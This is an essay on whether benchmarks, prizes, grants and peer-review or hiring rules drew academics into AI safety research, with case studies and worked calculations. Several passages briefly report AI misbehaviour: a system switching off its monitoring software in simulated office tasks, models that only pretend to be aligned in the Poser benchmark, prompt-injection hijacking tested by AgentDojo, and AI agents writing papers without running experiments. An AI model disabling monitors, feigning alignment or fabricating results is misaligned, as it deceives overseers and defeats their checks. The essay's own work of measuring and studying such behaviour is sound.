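To take up alignment, an academic has to know about the problem, take it seriously, think that work on it would be useful now, and see a way to build a career on it. Suppose 40% know about it and 60% of those take it seriously, which is close to what Gates found in 2022. Suppose also that 25% of those think the time is right, and that 10% of the remainder can find a project they could publish and get funded. These last two figures are invented. The number who take up alignment out of every 1,000 academics is then

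1,000 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 6

This table removes one obstacle at a time:

| Change to the example | Academics per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Everyone knows about the problem | 15 |
| Everyone who knows about it takes it seriously | 10 |
| Everyone who takes it seriously thinks the time is right | 24 |
| Everyone who thinks the time is right can build a career on it | 60 |

Career obstacles matter most in this example only because they have the smallest share. If that share were 50% instead of 10%, the starting figure would be 30, and removing the career obstacles would only double it. Nobody has measured that share or the share of academics who thought the time was right.

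The effect of removing career obstacles also depends on how many academics know about alignment and take it seriously. Suppose that in 2015 only 10% knew about it and 40% of those took it seriously, with the other shares unchanged. Then one academic in 1,000 would have worked on it, and removing every career obstacle would have raised that to 10 in 1,000. The same change in 2022 would have added 54 per 1,000, compared with nine in 2015. A missing benchmark can only deter someone who already knows and cares about the problem, and there were probably few such people before 2021.

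The steps aren't independent, though. A chatbot that misbehaves in public can make people aware of the problem, convince some of them and give them something to study, all at once. An attractive benchmark can also bring in people who skipped the earlier steps, as the benchmark for unfamiliar inputs probably did.

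## What happened when safety problems were given benchmarks?

After 2021, several organisations tried to attract researchers to AI safety with contests, prizes and grants. University teams took part in all of them. But safety research was already growing quickly before most of this money arrived, and many of the tests researchers adopted mainly measure how capable a model is.

### A contest without an automatic score

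BASALT, a contest at NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022, asked teams to build programs for four tasks in the video game Minecraft: finding a cave, making a scenic waterfall, penning animals and building a house in the style of a village. People can easily recognise a scenic waterfall, but writing a rule that rewards one is hard, and a badly written rule could fail as the boat-racing reward did. The organisers therefore supplied only recordings of people doing the tasks, with no reward. Human judges chose the better video in each pair they watched, and a rating system similar to those in chess turned their choices into a ranking.

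BASALT had a sister contest, MineRL Diamond, which used the same game but had a programmed reward. The first two columns of this table come from Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, and the last from Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*:

| | Diamond | BASALT 2021 | BASALT 2022 |
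|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed reward | Yes | No | Only in a practice task |
| Participants | About 450 | About 300 | 446 |
| Submissions | 1,190 | 271 | 504 |
| Submissions per participant | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

In 2021 BASALT attracted two-thirds as many people as Diamond but less than a quarter as many submissions. Shah and colleagues suspect that the lack of a reward function was one reason, because teams couldn't easily tell whether a change had helped. They also blame an awkward submission system, an unreliable public ranking and tasks that were too hard. Diamond probably also had more returning entrants, since similar contests had run since 2019, so the lack of a reward function may explain only part of the gap.

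The organisers added the practice task in 2022, and submissions nearly doubled. Milani and colleagues think the task was part of the reason. However, the number of teams that did more than resubmit the organisers' baseline rose only from 10 to 11, so most of the newcomers were probably inexperienced.

Universities were well represented among the winners. In 2022 a team from the games company NetEase came first, followed by one from universities in Finland, Germany and India, and one from Oxford. But the contest was meant to encourage research on learning from human feedback, and it didn't always reward that. None of the top teams in 2021 asked people for feedback during training, and the 2022 winner built its houses with hand-written routines. Another team combined recordings with people's preferences between videos, as the organisers had hoped, and scored slightly below the baseline. The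 organisers' advisers gave it a $1,000 research prize, while the winner received $7,000.

Human judging was also laborious. The 2022 ranking took 3,049 usable comparisons from 65 paid judges, so a student couldn't repeat it to test each new idea.

### Prizes for new benchmarks

The Center for AI Safety tried to increase the supply of benchmarks. In autumn 2022 the ML Safety Newsletter promised a $500,000 competition, and the center then offered $50,000 to $100,000 for each winning idea. Entrants needed to submit only a short description of a benchmark. The Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was due to provide the money, but FTX went bankrupt that November and the competition never ran in that form.

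The competition returned in March 2024 as SafeBench, with $250,000 from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Entrants now had to submit a paper or a thorough description with source code, and the rules required a clear separation between safety and capability. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, SafeBench drew nearly 100 entries. Three won $50,000 each and five won $20,000 each.

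University researchers built at least two of the three top winners. Stanford students and professors made Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. The company Invariant Labs and the university ETH Zurich made AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack an AI system by hiding instructions in the data it reads. Cybench's early users included Anthropic and the American and British governments' AI safety institutes.

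The prizes may not have caused much of this work. The average payout across nearly 100 entries was about $2,500, which is little for a benchmark that takes months to build, and most entrants probably valued a publication more than a small chance of a prize. Anyone who published a benchmark after the launch could enter it. AgentDojo appeared at NeurIPS 2024, whose submission deadlines fell two to three months after SafeBench opened, so its makers had probably started before the launch.

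Most of the winners also dealt with hacking, attacks on models or dangerous knowledge. Only two of the eight were closely related to whether a system might pursue goals that its designers didn't intend. One of them, Poser, consists of 324 pairs of models. In each pair, one model behaves well consistently and the other only pretends to, and researchers have to tell them apart by examining their internal workings. In the other benchmark, models answer more than 13,000 questions about what they are and what situation they are in.

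Dan Hendrycks also helped organise a workshop on machine learning safety at NeurIPS in 2022. Workshops accept shorter and less finished papers than the main conference, and authors can usually submit the same work to a main conference later. This lowers the risk of trying an unfamiliar subject, but a workshop paper counts for less on a CV. Most counts of conference papers leave workshops out, so their effect on who took up safety is hard to see.

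### Government money for guarantees

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science, offered money for safety research without setting a benchmark. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) announced $20 million over two years for universities and non-profits, and Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to the programme. NSF wrote that scores on a fixed test set give only limited assurance about how a system will behave in unprecedented conditions. It excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by raising accuracy on standard tasks. Applicants had to define safety precisely for their system and explain how they would show that the system met the definition.

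In October 2023 NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, all led by universities. The grants averaged about $1 million over three or four years, at least four times the average annual funding per project from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition. Academics were evidently willing to propose safety research without a shared benchmark if the grant was large enough and the funder said clearly what it wanted.

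Many of the projects were about self-driving cars, robots and power grids, and only two were mainly about systems that generate text or other content. A team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison planned to work on detecting unfamiliar data, for which Hendrycks and Gimpel had published a baseline in 2016. The projects addressed real safety problems, but many of these problems belong to long-established parts of engineering. As with the 2015 grants, some recipients may just have found a new source of money for existing work.

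### Why the timing proves little

Safety papers at the main conferences multiplied after 2021, with the largest jump between 2023 and 2024. It would be easy to credit the new incentives, but a great deal else happened in the same few years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| February 2023 | NSF announces its programme |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
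| May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and executives sign a warning that AI could cause human extinction |
| September 2023 | Submissions close for ICLR 2024 |
| October 2023 | NSF announces its first grants |
| February 2024 | Submissions close for ICML 2024 |
| March 2024 | SafeBench opens |
| May 2024 | Submissions close for NeurIPS 2024 |

SafeBench opened too late to affect what researchers submitted to ICLR or ICML in 2024, and hardly any NSF project could have produced a paper by then. So these two programmes can't have caused most of the jump, though they may have added to later growth.

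The first NSF grants weren't independent of the other events either. The GRASP Lab, a robotics group at the University of Pennsylvania that shared in them, introduced its award by discussing ChatGPT and its rivals. NSF announced the programme only three months after ChatGPT's release, so planning had probably begun before the release, but the publicity around ChatGPT may have affected who applied.

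Benchmarks in general are a better candidate explanation for the jump, because many appeared before it. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, shows that the number of new ones rose by 307% in 2023, then fell by 18% in 2024 and more steeply in 2025. Papers using these benchmarks would have appeared a little later, when the number of safety papers did rise. But the catalogue links the 2023 surge to GPT-4 and the attention it drew, which could have produced both the benchmarks and the papers. Only seven of the benchmarks are in its "Popular" category, so most can't have attracted many people.

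### Did the measured topics grow faster?

If benchmarks drew academics to safety, topics with accepted benchmarks should have grown faster than similar topics without them. As an invented example, suppose both kinds of topic started with 20 papers a year, and the benchmarked ones reached 120 while the others reached 80. General interest in safety would then explain the fourfold rise to 80, and benchmarks might explain the additional 40 papers. A real comparison would need yearly paper counts for each topic and the date each benchmark became popular.

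The nearest evidence comes from Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, a study of whether safety research addresses harm to Black people. Silva used language models to sort 2,182 safety papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by main topic. The last column here is a rough judgement and isn't part of Silva's data:

| Topic | Papers | Accepted way to keep score |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | No |
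| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | Yes, the share of attacks that succeed |
| Alignment training | 398 | Partly, through tests of which answers people prefer |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't easily check) | 113 | Partly, through sets of hard questions |
| Agent foundations (the theory of idealised agents) | 37 | No |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | Hardly any until recently |
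| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned system can do) | 2 | Hardly any until recently |

Interpretability, the largest topic, is still an exception to the claim that academics work only on problems with benchmarks. But the next two largest topics have usable scores, and several topics without them are tiny. Silva also found that safety research shifted over time from understanding models towards attacking and constraining language models, work that is easier to score.

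Better models could also explain this shift. Nobody could study how to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules until chatbots had them, and research on scheming may have had to wait for models capable of it. The small totals also partly reflect the method, because each paper was counted under only one main topic. A paper that used interpretability to detect deception could have been counted under either topic.

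Research on AI ethics, which includes fairness and privacy, had many of the same advantages. In Silva's sample, 69% of ethics papers used automated metrics, compared with 94% of safety papers. Yet ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of all accepted papers, while safety's share rose about thirteenfold. Having something to measure was clearly not enough to make a subject grow quickly, so something else must have favoured safety, most likely the arrival of capable chatbots, new funding and the public warnings.

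Benchmarks probably did affect which safety problems the newcomers chose. The evidence that they brought the newcomers in is much weaker.

### Safety tests that track capability

Even if benchmarks attract researchers, they may attract them to the wrong work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models do better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable overall. One of the researchers was Hendrycks, a leading advocate of safety benchmarks, so he was partly checking what those benchmarks had achieved.

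They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They rescaled each test so that its scores had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. If *B* is the table of scores and *w* the list of weights, the capability score of model *i* is

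*c*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *B*<sub>ij</sub>*w*<sub>j</sub>

This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the 12 tests. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. With *n* models and no ties, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*<sub>i</sub>² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d*<sub>i</sub> is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose there are five models, and the rankings differ only in that the third and fourth models swap places. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite ones −100%.

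For comparison, two ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results, with every test scored so that higher means safer:

| Safety test | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Oversight of answers about long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82% |
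| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally | 33% |
| GCG | Resisting automated attacks | −28% |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

About half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely, so a company could train a larger model, report a better TruthfulQA score and call it progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They think academics applying for safety grants face a similar temptation. The negative figures are a concern because they mean that safety scores fell as capability rose. More capable models were more likely to flatter users and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

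The choice of metric can matter as much as the topic. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common metric, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the result, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. It can be split into two parts:

Brier score = squared calibration error + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

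where *p* is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 because the first model knows more. Across the chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues measured only the calibration error, the correlation was 20.1%.

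A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety test is useless. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, which would produce the correlation even if capability had no effect on safety. Researchers can also hold general ability roughly fixed by comparing two training methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues reply that such controls seldom last once a benchmark becomes popular. They also argue that if larger models will solve a problem anyway, safety researchers should work on something else. That is a good reason to avoid some of these tests, particularly for academics, who can't compete on model size.

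### Better measures are slower

A safety benchmark can be independent of capability and still measure harm poorly. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of harmful requests. Only two tested for unanticipated kinds of failure. Pass or fail rates, which count a rude answer and a dangerous one equally, were the main or only measure in 166. Of the 36 that distinguished degrees of harm, 14 included a principled reason for their scale.

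Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to follow older branches of safety engineering, where risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it does. Suppose two chatbots each fail on 2% of dangerous requests, but the first receives such a request in every 1,000 conversations and the second in every 10,000. The first will fail about 20 times per million conversations and the second about twice. If their failures are equally serious, the first carries ten times the risk, even though both have the same benchmark score. Yu and colleagues also recommend that benchmark makers state which risks they leave out, which only about a third do, and search more openly for new failures.

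*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes going further and measuring what people can do with a model. The measure would be people's performance on a harmful task with the model's help, divided by their performance with ordinary tools such as a search engine. If people complete 10% of the steps with ordinary tools and 30% with the model, the ratio is 3. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they would need harmless tasks that predict performance on dangerous ones. These trials can take months, and companies release new models much more often than that.

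Both proposals would probably make safety tests more informative, but they would also make the tests slower and harder to reduce to one number. Speed and simplicity were supposed to attract academics. For example, a student with a deadline can test a model on 500 harmful requests in an afternoon.

### Looking where the light is

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the problem is more fundamental than badly designed tests. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he argues that most safety researchers work on problems that are easy to make progress on, whether or not solving them would help people survive much more capable AI. He compares these researchers to a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

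Wentworth explains this mainly by selection. In his example, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, enter the field. Alice looks for a way to make an AI system reveal what it knows, even when someone has tampered with the sensors people would use to check. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for another subject. Bob picks an easier problem and produces some small results. He feels he is making progress, and funders can see it, so he stays. Over time the field fills with people like Bob. Wentworth adds that many newcomers notice the hard problem, see no way to start, and switch to something easier, then find a reason why the easier work is useful.

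Wentworth's account of Alice and Bob doesn't rely on conference reviewers. He is describing people on training programmes and small grants, many of them outside universities. If he is right, the pull towards measurable work doesn't depend on academic publishing, and the safety community couldn't escape it by staying away from universities. He proposes recruiting people with about the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who he thinks can see where to start on the hard problems, and letting them form a largely separate community.

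But Wentworth assumes that most of the field is looking in the wrong place, and he says he isn't trying to convince people who disagree. He also accepts that his selection story would work the same way if the easy problems happened to be the right ones, so it explains how a field could go wrong but doesn't show that this one has.

One reply is that partial measures train people, produce tools and lead to better measures later. Wentworth regards arguments like this as excuses, but BASALT offers some support for them. In 2021 the judges called 80% of comparisons a draw. The next year the organisers recruited judges differently and made them explain their choices, and draws fell to between 28% and 44%, depending on the task. The programs had also improved, which may explain part of the drop. Some contestants went on to harder problems. Tom Lieberum, who took part in 2021 while at the University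 of Amsterdam, later helped write Google DeepMind's tests for dangerous capabilities. He may have entered because he already cared about safety, and a few careers can't show what usually happens.

Measures can also get worse. According to Ren and colleagues, early work on whether image classifiers can cope with blurred or noisy pictures used metrics that adjusted for a model's general accuracy, but later researchers drifted to tests that tracked accuracy more closely. The reply to Wentworth depends on researchers moving from easy measures to harder questions, and researchers who are rewarded for easy scores have little reason to do that.

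Silva counted 2,182 safety papers, of which 28 were about control, scheming and deception, tests of dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. This suggests that few academics had moved into these areas by 2025. The count understates the total work on them, because companies and non-profits do much of it and often publish it outside the main conferences.

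## Can reviewing and hiring rules be changed to reward unmeasured problems?

Some journals, conferences and hiring committees have made it easier to get credit for work that has no benchmark score. Hardly anyone has measured whether these changes affect which problems researchers choose. The most promising changes reduce the number of papers a young researcher needs, but they rely more on the judgement of whoever reads those papers.

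### Accepting papers without a record

The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) began accepting submissions in March 2022 (Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle, *TMLR is now accepting submissions*, 2022). Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers judge whether convincing evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. A reviewer who is unsure whether readers would be interested should assume they would be. Reviewers can't reject a paper because it sets no record or because its method isn't novel enough. The journal marks papers it considers especially important with a label such as "Featured", so the decision to publish doesn't depend on a guess about impact.

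These rules would help the study of 200 simulated office tasks, in which a system switched off its monitoring software three times. TMLR lets authors close a gap between claims and evidence by running more experiments or by claiming less. The paper could drop any suggestion that the system has goals of its own and report only how often, and in what circumstances, it switched off the monitor, which would surely interest some readers.

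TMLR published just over 900 papers in 2024, up from 550 in 2023 (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024, *2024 TMLR Annual Report*). The 2024 total is about a tenth of what ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted that year. The journal was receiving around 150 submissions a month, so it seems to publish roughly half of them. Authors have a better chance there than at a conference, but a hiring committee learns less from an acceptance. The figures show that many authors want such a journal, but they don't measure how many of the papers were on unmeasured problems.

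Conferences have also started accepting papers that argue about which problems matter. Lipton and Steinhardt asked for such papers in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) because no algorithm or experiment can settle whether a problem is worth studying. By 2024 ICML was publishing position papers, including one by Karl and colleagues that made the case for negative results. A position paper can explain why alignment deserves attention, but it doesn't make progress on alignment, and few students could build a thesis from such papers.

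Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed in 2025 that conferences add a track for refutations and critiques of published work. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a case that suggests the field could use one. A series of apparent advances turned out to come from better tuning, and a design that had hardly changed since 1997 beat them all. But a researcher who checks a benchmark record is still working on a benchmarked problem, so the track would do more to encourage this neglected checking than to draw researchers to neglected problems.

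Registered reports go further by having reviewers judge the question and the plan, and the journal agrees to publish before anyone has results. Authors then gain nothing by choosing a project that is likely to beat a baseline. The format would suit the office-task study, because authors and reviewers could agree beforehand on what a count of zero would mean. The main drawback is the delay. ICLR's current round takes almost twelve weeks from deadline to decision, so a student who had to wait that long before starting would need nine months to finish a six-month project. In pre-registration, a weaker practice, researchers file a plan without any promise of publication. Karl and colleagues report that even this hasn't caught on in machine learning, despite a NeurIPS workshop, partly because the field moves fast and researchers change their plans as they go. Machine learning therefore has little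 experience from which to measure an effect.

### Paying for better reviews

In *Want Better ML Reviews?*, Zhong (2026) proposes giving reviewers points that they could spend at any participating conference. An ordinary review might earn one point and an emergency review two. An author could spend 50 points on an additional expert reviewer for a borderline paper, or 100 on free registration. Nobody could buy points or give them away.

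The extra expert could matter a good deal to someone with an unusual paper, since such papers are the most likely to go to reviewers from outside their subfield. But with these point values, which are only illustrative, a researcher who wrote five reviews for each of three conferences a year would need more than three years to earn one. Zhong also suggests a deposit of ten points per submission, which authors would lose if the paper fell short of a fair attempt. The deposit is meant to discourage unready work, but it could also discourage risky work if reviewers who doubt that a problem matters all give the paper low scores.

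Zhong admits that the proposal has no experimental results behind it, and argues that nobody can rewind history to compare one set of conference rules with another. But ICML did compare two rules in its 2026 experiment on reviewers' use of language models. Some reviewers broke the outright ban, and Dudík reports that 36.5% of those allowed limited help admitted to at least one use that their policy forbade, so changing the instructions may not be enough to change reviewing. A conference could still run the same kind of experiment with TMLR's criteria, by giving them to a random half of its reviewers and checking whether papers without benchmark scores did any better.

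### Changing what counts as a contribution

NeurIPS has a separate track, called Datasets & Benchmarks in 2025, for people who build tests and collect data. Someone who turns an unmeasured problem into a benchmarked one can get a paper at a leading conference for that alone. Some journals also specialize in such work, though DMLR's *Acceptance criteria* require a contribution to be scientifically "significant", a word that TMLR deliberately avoids.

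These venues mostly help with problems that people almost know how to measure. They offer little to a researcher who is still working out what to measure. They may also encourage tests that few people use, which is already the case with most safety benchmarks.

In 2026 NeurIPS also began asking authors to choose a contribution type, according to *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026). Reviewers are supposed to judge novelty relative to that type, and the types leave room for negative results and infrastructure. If reviewers comply, a paper without a record benchmark score no longer competes directly with papers that have one. It is too early to know whether this has changed what people submit.

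AAAI, a large general conference on AI, has run a special track on alignment. Its reviewers presumably accept that the subject matters, so authors don't have to argue that point, which is the hardest one to make. But their papers may reach fewer people outside the subject, and some authors may relabel existing work to fit, as some applicants for the 2015 grants seem to have done. Safety research can also grow without a separate track. ICLR just lists safety among its topics, and safety papers at the main conferences have multiplied.

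### Counting fewer papers

The boldest recent changes come from theoretical computer science, where researchers prove theorems about computation and seldom use benchmarks. The changes are a response to papers written with AI, and mainstream machine learning has not adopted them.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in its field, has new rules for 2027. Each author may appear on at most five submissions. Submissions carry their authors' names, and the organisers post them all publicly. Authors must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk about the paper, for reviewers only. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch the talk, but let them reject a paper for a poor talk alone. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* calls these rules an experiment. The committee worries that authors can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding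 them, and would then be unable to answer questions at the conference.

The rules should help reviewers and authors who know their subject well, but they require authors to do extra work and give up anonymity. The only result so far is the number of submissions. STOC received about 800 in each of the previous two years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. STOC's public list shows 1,665. The limit didn't keep the total at its earlier level, though there might have been many more submissions without it. Decisions are due on 1 February 2027, according to STOC's call for papers.

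Zhong gives a reason to expect little from such limits. At ICLR in 2025, one person was an author of 42 submissions, but nobody was the first author of more than seven, so a limit may mostly remove names from papers that their other authors would submit anyway. ICLR's limit of 20 would have affected fewer than 0.2% of the previous year's authors.

Limiting how many papers a hiring committee considers affects careers directly. A group of theory faculty has asked departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, plus any number of earlier ones. They also want departments to test how well candidates understand those works, for example through a blackboard talk. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, recommends the guidelines and points out that even before AI, young researchers were splitting their work into the smallest pieces a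 conference would take, because deans count papers rather than read them.

The earlier example of a student with four years for research shows how such a rule might work. Eight benchmarked projects produce 3.2 papers on average, and four unmeasured projects produce one. Suppose a committee gives one point for a benchmarked paper and three for an unmeasured one (these values are invented):

| | Eight benchmarked projects | Four unmeasured projects |
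|---|---|---|
| All papers count | 3.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Only the best three count | 2.6 points | 3.0 points |

The limit reverses the ranking because the benchmark student's fourth and fifth papers no longer count. But the ranking reverses only if the committee already thinks one paper on an unmeasured problem can be worth three on benchmarked problems. If it values both kinds of paper equally, the benchmark student still ranks higher, by 2.6 to 1.0.

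European institutions have more experience with judging applicants on a few papers. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts writes that the German and Dutch research funders judge applicants' records on a few attached publications, and that every hiring committee she has sat on asked for three papers. Only one or two of the jobs she applied for did the same, and some committee members still counted papers until someone reminded them not to. She says that applicants for such posts care only about their three best papers. This is one person's experience, but researchers could test the effect of the limit by comparing what applicants worked on before and after a funder introduced it.

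A department that changes its rules alone may disadvantage its own students, but Harlev, a doctoral student in applied mathematics, argues in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026) that institutions shouldn't wait for each other. Harlev wants hiring committees to state in this year's job advertisements which activities they value, and then to reward those activities. Harlev also thinks small journals and conferences can move first because they can decide quickly. An early announcement may help a student choosing a four-year project more than a better rule that arrives after the thesis is finished.

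### What cheap papers do to the value of a score

AI tools could make benchmarked work less attractive, since a record means less when almost anyone can produce one. They could also make it more attractive, because overloaded reviewers need something quick to check. Both effects appear if the student in the example can use AI to finish a benchmarked project in three months instead of six, while the resulting flood of papers halves the chance of acceptance:

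| | Projects in four years | Chance for each project | Chance of at least three papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI tools | 8 | 40% | 68% |
| Flooded field, student uses the tools | 16 | 20% | 65% |
| Flooded field, student doesn't | 8 | 20% | 20% |

Because each submission is worth half as much, the student has to produce twice as many to keep almost the same position. So as long as employers count papers, a fall in the value of each one won't necessarily push anyone towards unmeasured problems.

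Theoretical computer science shows that the value of an easily checked result can fall further. A proof, like a benchmark score, can convince readers who know nothing about its author. Now that AI can find proofs, STOC and the theory faculty also want authors to demonstrate understanding. Machine learning committees might come to ask the same of authors who set benchmark records.

For now, the pressure on reviewers probably discourages work on unmeasured problems. The organisers of ICLR write that even established researchers feel they must use AI to produce far more papers than anyone can review. Lipton and Steinhardt suspected in 2018 that overburdened reviewers fall into a "check-list" mentality, which rewards formulaic papers over ambitious ones. AI reviewers may have the same bias. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human selectors favoured the more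 novel proposals and the language model GPT-4o did not.

But a number in a table is also easy to make up. In *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (2026), Nihar Shah lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 that had placeholders where results belonged. One stated that all its values were simulated and should be replaced with real ones. Shah doesn't claim that AI wrote these papers or that their authors meant to deceive anyone, and 20 is a tiny number for a conference of this size. However, authors who invent results rarely label them. In an experiment described by Liu and colleagues, AI agents wrote papers without running any experiments, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. In another experiment, an auditor looking for hidden flaws in AI-written research was right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript and 81.5% with the records of how the work was done.

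If conferences demand such records, benchmark scores may become more trustworthy and so remain attractive to researchers. The same records would help less with the office-task study, because counting was not the hard part. Papers that are easy to produce will therefore probably draw machine learning researchers more strongly toward benchmarks until employers stop judging candidates by how many papers they have.

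### Judging without numbers

Benchmark scores also protect little-known researchers. A student at an obscure university who beats a famous laboratory on a public benchmark has evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's name. If reviewers stop asking for scores, they may judge papers by reputation or by their own taste, and STOC's decision to show reviewers the authors' names makes it easier to judge by reputation.

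Reviewers may also just replace benchmark numbers with another shortcut. Lipton and Steinhardt recall that early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague told him his paper needed more equations, because reviewers find them convincing and not because they would improve the paper. Reviewers' taste can also be biased against novel work. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment that randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that highly novel proposals received lower scores. Research on an unmeasured problem is often novel, so dropping the demand for numbers might not help the researchers who do it.

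This objection applies especially to the hiring proposal, which only works if somebody reads the three papers. When Fortnow chaired a department, he asked each candidate for a single paper, and he isn't sure his colleagues always read even that. Recommendation letters are a poor substitute, since their writers exaggerate and many letters now seem to be written by AI. He suggests AI could read applications, especially those from less familiar universities, more thoroughly than committees do, but he suspects departments would feel uneasy about using it.

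TMLR largely avoids the problem by asking reviewers to judge less. They check the evidence and give the author the benefit of the doubt about whether the paper is interesting, so a famous name or a fashionable topic should matter less. But hiring and grant committees still have to choose among the researchers who publish, and a committee with 300 applications and no time to read the papers will be tempted to count them.
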